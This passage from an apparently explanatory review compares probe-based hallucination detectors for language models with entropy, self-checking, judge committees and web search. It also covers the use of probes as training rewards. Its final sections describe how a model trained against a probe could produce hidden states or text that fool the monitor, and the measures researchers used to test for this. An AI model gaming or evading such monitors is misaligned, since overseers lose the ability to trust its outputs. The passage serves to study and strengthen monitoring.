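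A second version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to the model's existing weights, so that training can change the hidden states to make errors easier to detect. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. To measure semantic entropy in long answers, the researchers cut the text off just before each entity and sampled ten continuations.

| Test data | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
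|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The last row is surprising because the training data contained no HealthBench or MATH answers. A probe trained on invented names and dates also gives wrong solutions higher scores than right ones, which suggests that it detects something broader than fabricated entities.

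The probes' lead over semantic entropy in long answers is large, but they learned from thousands of labels produced by the same pipeline that labelled the test answers, while semantic entropy used no labels. Sampling also suits long text poorly, because a model can continue a paragraph in many different and equally true ways. On short answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy, which takes almost no compute, scored higher than the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.94 against 0.92). The TriviaQA scores are inflated for every method, since the researchers kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

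Han, Band and colleagues also reported in 2025 that simple factuality probes detect hallucinations in long-form text. Ehsan and colleagues cite this work as one reason for trying probes on answers about images.

Probes for monitoring long answers need to be trained on labeled long answers, even though short answers are much cheaper to label. Probes trained on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers did, no matter how many trivia examples the researchers added. The loss was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones.

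### Keeping the model's behaviour stable

A linear probe leaves the model as it was. Adapters change the weights that also produce the text, so a better detector may come with a worse writer. Obeso and colleagues limited the damage with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × KL divergence

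The researchers tested the effect on Llama-3.1-8B, including on its accuracy on the MMLU exam. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original model's.

| Detector | AUROC | Win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

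The penalty gives up only 0.004 of AUROC and removes the loss of quality, so there is little reason to use adapters without it.

Some of the lightly constrained adapters had an unplanned side effect. When asked about collagen for arthritis, the original model listed studies that looked invented and gave full references for them. The adapted model also named studies, but wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them. The researchers saw this only in selected examples, and only when the probe read the last layer.

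### Stopping before a wrong answer

Because the detector scores each token as it appears, a system can stop the model mid-answer and return "I don't know" instead. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, stopping whenever a token scored above 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9 to 50.4 per cent, while the share of all questions it attempted fell from 76.1 to 19.1 per cent.

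Multiplying these figures gives the outcomes per 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the detector | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| With the detector | 10 | 9 | 81 |

The detector removes 83 per cent of the wrong answers and 55 per cent of the right ones. That could be worthwhile where a wrong answer does real harm, but most users would find the system unhelpful, and the researchers call the trade-off impractical for ordinary use. Stopping an answer as soon as one token scores high probably makes the trade-off worse, since every additional token is another chance of a false alarm.

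The result also depends on how many of the questions the model can answer correctly. With the same threshold, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 5.5 to 11.3 per cent. The detector removed most of its errors, but nearly nine in ten of the remaining answers were wrong.

### What the alternatives cost

A linear probe computes one dot product per token or response, which Rathmayr and colleagues measured at under half a millisecond for a whole response. Nearly all the time goes to running the observer model over the text once, and a probe on the generating model avoids that step.

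Semantic entropy multiplies the computation needed for a short answer by five to ten. For long text, the version that Obeso and colleagues tested generates ten continuations per entity, or 600 for an answer with 60 entities, and then calls GPT-4.1 to group them by meaning.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an even larger advantage for probes over sampling, in models compressed to run on cheaper hardware. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best probe beat the best sampling method by at least 0.367 AUROC, with a median gap of 0.453. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, sampling must have scored below about 0.55 in half of the combinations, hardly better than guessing. Sampling scored far higher on trivia in the other experiments, so much of the gap probably comes from data on which sampling fails.

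Asking a model whether it fabricated something is simple but works poorly on long answers. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination, AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia and 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question barely helped, so the problem was not just a bad prompt.

A committee of separate judge models can do better than probes. For answers about images, Ehsan and colleagues correlated each method's score for every character with the share of annotators who had marked it. Across four languages, the correlations were 0.46 to 0.54 for a committee of five judges and 0.41 to 0.50 for the best probes. The committee requires running five large models, while the probe needs one pass through a model with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

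Web search is the only one of these checks that can find a fact missing from every model involved, but it is also the slowest and most expensive. Labelling one long answer with Claude and search took 45 seconds and cost about $0.70. At that price, labelling the roughly 22,000 long answers used to train the Llama probes cost about $15,000. Obeso and colleagues published the labels so that others can reuse them.

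### When fabrications are rare

On long answers, the detector with adapters catches about 70 per cent of the fabricated entities if one accepts false alarms on 10 per cent of the sound ones. Whether that is good enough depends on the base rate r:

precision = recall × r / (recall × r + false-alarm rate × (1 − r))

Take an answer with 60 entities, three of which are fabricated, so that r is 5 per cent. The detector flags 2.1 of the three on average, and also 5.7 of the 57 sound entities. Precision is 2.1/7.8 = 0.27, so nearly three flags in four are wrong. The same detector looks quite different at other base rates:

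| Base rate | Precision at 70% recall and 10% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.88 |

As models improve, the base rate of fabrications falls, and a smaller share of an unchanged detector's flags are correct. At a base rate of 5 per cent, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 10 to 3.7 per cent, with no loss of recall, for half of the flags to be correct.

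Vankadaru and colleagues measured precision directly on medical questions, setting each model's threshold so that the probe caught 90 per cent of the wrong answers. The last column below is calculated from the other figures with the same formula.

| Model | Base rate | Precision at 90% recall | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 45% | 0.64 | 41% |
| Meditron-7B | 56% | 0.74 | 40% |
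| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 57% | 0.74 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 0.41 | 33% |

They describe Meditron and PMC-LLaMA as the best performers here. But those models are wrong more than half the time, so flagging every answer would give a precision of 0.56 or 0.57. Llama's probe has twice the precision of flagging every Llama answer, and it raises the fewest false alarms. Its precision would be 0.77 if Llama were wrong as often as Meditron, but would fall to 0.12 if Llama were wrong 5 per cent of the time.

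Low precision matters less if a flag triggers a second check instead of a warning to the user. At the 5 per cent base rate, the entity detector flags 13 per cent of all entities. Searching the web only for those would take 87 per cent fewer searches than checking every entity, and would still find up to 70 per cent of the fabrications. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement, in which a checker that needs more compute takes over when the probe's result is uncertain. The 30 per cent of fabrications that the detector misses would still reach users, who might wrongly assume that unflagged text had passed a check.

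### When a sparse probe is worth having

For detection alone, a probe on the whole hidden state is usually a better choice than a sparse one. With 4,096 weights, it takes up only about 16 kilobytes, so replacing it with a few dozen neurons saves a negligible amount of memory. More elaborate probes don't seem necessary either. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026), a linear probe with an L2 penalty had an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complex designs. Removing the single direction between the average hallucinated and average sound states reduced detection to chance. Lee, Seo and Lim limit this conclusion to paired examples, which are tidier than ordinary answers.

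Sparse probes save storage for anyone who wants to keep the activations. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, one layer's hidden states take about 8 megabytes at two bytes per number, while the activations of 35 neurons take 70 kilobytes. This saving could be useful to someone auditing millions of past answers. But it lasts only as long as the chosen neurons remain the right ones, and in the retests, training on a new sample of data often led to different neurons being selected.

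Which neurons are most informative also depends on the token position. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons at different positions and compared the 50 best at each. The Jaccard index was between 0.004 and 0.032, so at most about three of the 50 were the same. The overall pattern of activation across larger sets of neurons stayed similar. A sparse probe fitted at one position may therefore use mostly uninformative neurons at another.

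H-Neuron detectors also need a separate step to find the answer tokens. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, which is acceptable in research on trivia, but in a running system the extra call would cost far more than the probe. In a long answer, a person or a program would first have to mark every factual detail. A dense token-level probe doesn't need this step because it can score every token.

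The better reason to train a sparse probe is that researchers can inspect it, which can expose the kinds of shortcut described earlier. This is worth doing before trusting a detector, even if the one eventually deployed is dense. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether their own probes reveal anything about how hallucinations arise or only rely on surface features of the language.

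### Labels, access and updates

A probe needs labelled examples that resemble the text it will monitor, because probes often fail on new tasks. Even when the examples are suitable, entity labels can miss false claims about real entities. One answer in the long-form data stated that the US Senate never ratified a certain treaty because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. The Senate and Jackson are both real, so if the claim is false, the error is in how the answer relates them. The annotators sometimes labelled a whole phrase in such cases, but the method doesn't target these errors or mistakes in reasoning.

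The user also needs access to hidden states, which companies that sell models through an interface don't normally provide. An open observer model can process the text instead, but this takes extra computation. On closed-book answers, the observer can check only facts it has learned.

Updating a model changes its hidden states, so a probe fitted to the old version may work less well on the new one, depending on the update. Even if the probe still ranks answers well, as happened when Gao and colleagues moved their probes to base models, the old threshold may no longer be right. Operators should therefore re-test the threshold on fresh labelled answers after every update. Switching to an entirely different model requires a new probe, but not necessarily new labels. In the long-form experiments, a probe for Mistral-Small-24B came within 0.02 AUROC of its usual score when trained on text written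 by Llama-3.1-8B.

### Probes as training rewards

Besides warning users, a probe can help train the model to fabricate less. Prasad and colleagues, at the company Goodfire, did this with Gemma-3-12B. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and checking thousands of long answers by web search would be very expensive, so they used probes, which are cheaper.

The procedure starts with two monitoring probes, one that finds the entities in an answer and one that estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags an entity, the system prompts the model, in a separate context, to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it. Two further probes, trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, then grade withdrawals and corrections. The original Gemma model rates legibility and relevance, and the reward is the probe's score multiplied by these ratings.

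After training, hallucinations fell by 58 per cent when the system chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of these 58 points came from the model itself making fewer false claims, and another 13 came from the corrections themselves. The remaining 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing, which reduced errors in the text that followed. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, Gemma without this training achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent. Much of the 58 per cent reduction therefore depends on running the probes continuously.

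The monitor caught 56 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85 per cent of its flags were correct. That precision is much higher than in the worked example above, but the base rate of hallucination is probably higher too, because the prompts require many specific details from a fairly small model. Of the hallucinations that the monitor caught, the model fixed 22 per cent, properly withdrew 36 per cent and mishandled the rest. It therefore resolved about a third of all its hallucinations.

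Computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini with search would have cost an estimated $344,000. After training, the model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

A model trained against a probe may learn to produce hidden states that the probe scores well without becoming more truthful, which would make the probe useless as a monitor. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by computing rewards from the hidden states of the frozen original model as it processed the trained model's text, so training could raise the reward only by changing the text.

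The signal seems to have survived training. When the researchers used the reward probes to choose among corrections, the success rate was essentially the same whether the probes read the original model or the trained one, although they ran this comparison only once. The monitoring probes also still worked on the trained model, but they were not used in the reward, so training put less pressure on them.

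*Drop the Act* (2026) describes a related test on a different problem, reasoning that a model continues to write after it has settled on an answer. The researchers used a probe to filter training examples, then checked whether the same frozen probe still recognised such reasoning. On coding problems its AUROC was 1.000 before, during and after training, which is good evidence that the model did not learn to evade the probe in this case. But detecting fabrications is much harder than a task on which a probe makes no ranking errors, and a less accurate probe leaves more mistakes for the training to exploit.

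A model could also evade detection through the text it writes. In the Goodfire experiment, Gemini with web search both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results. If Gemini tends to accept certain kinds of false claim, the probes may have learned to reward them, and the evaluation would count them as successes. The researchers audited some of the judgements by hand. In a stricter test, people who had no part in producing the training labels would check the trained model's answers.
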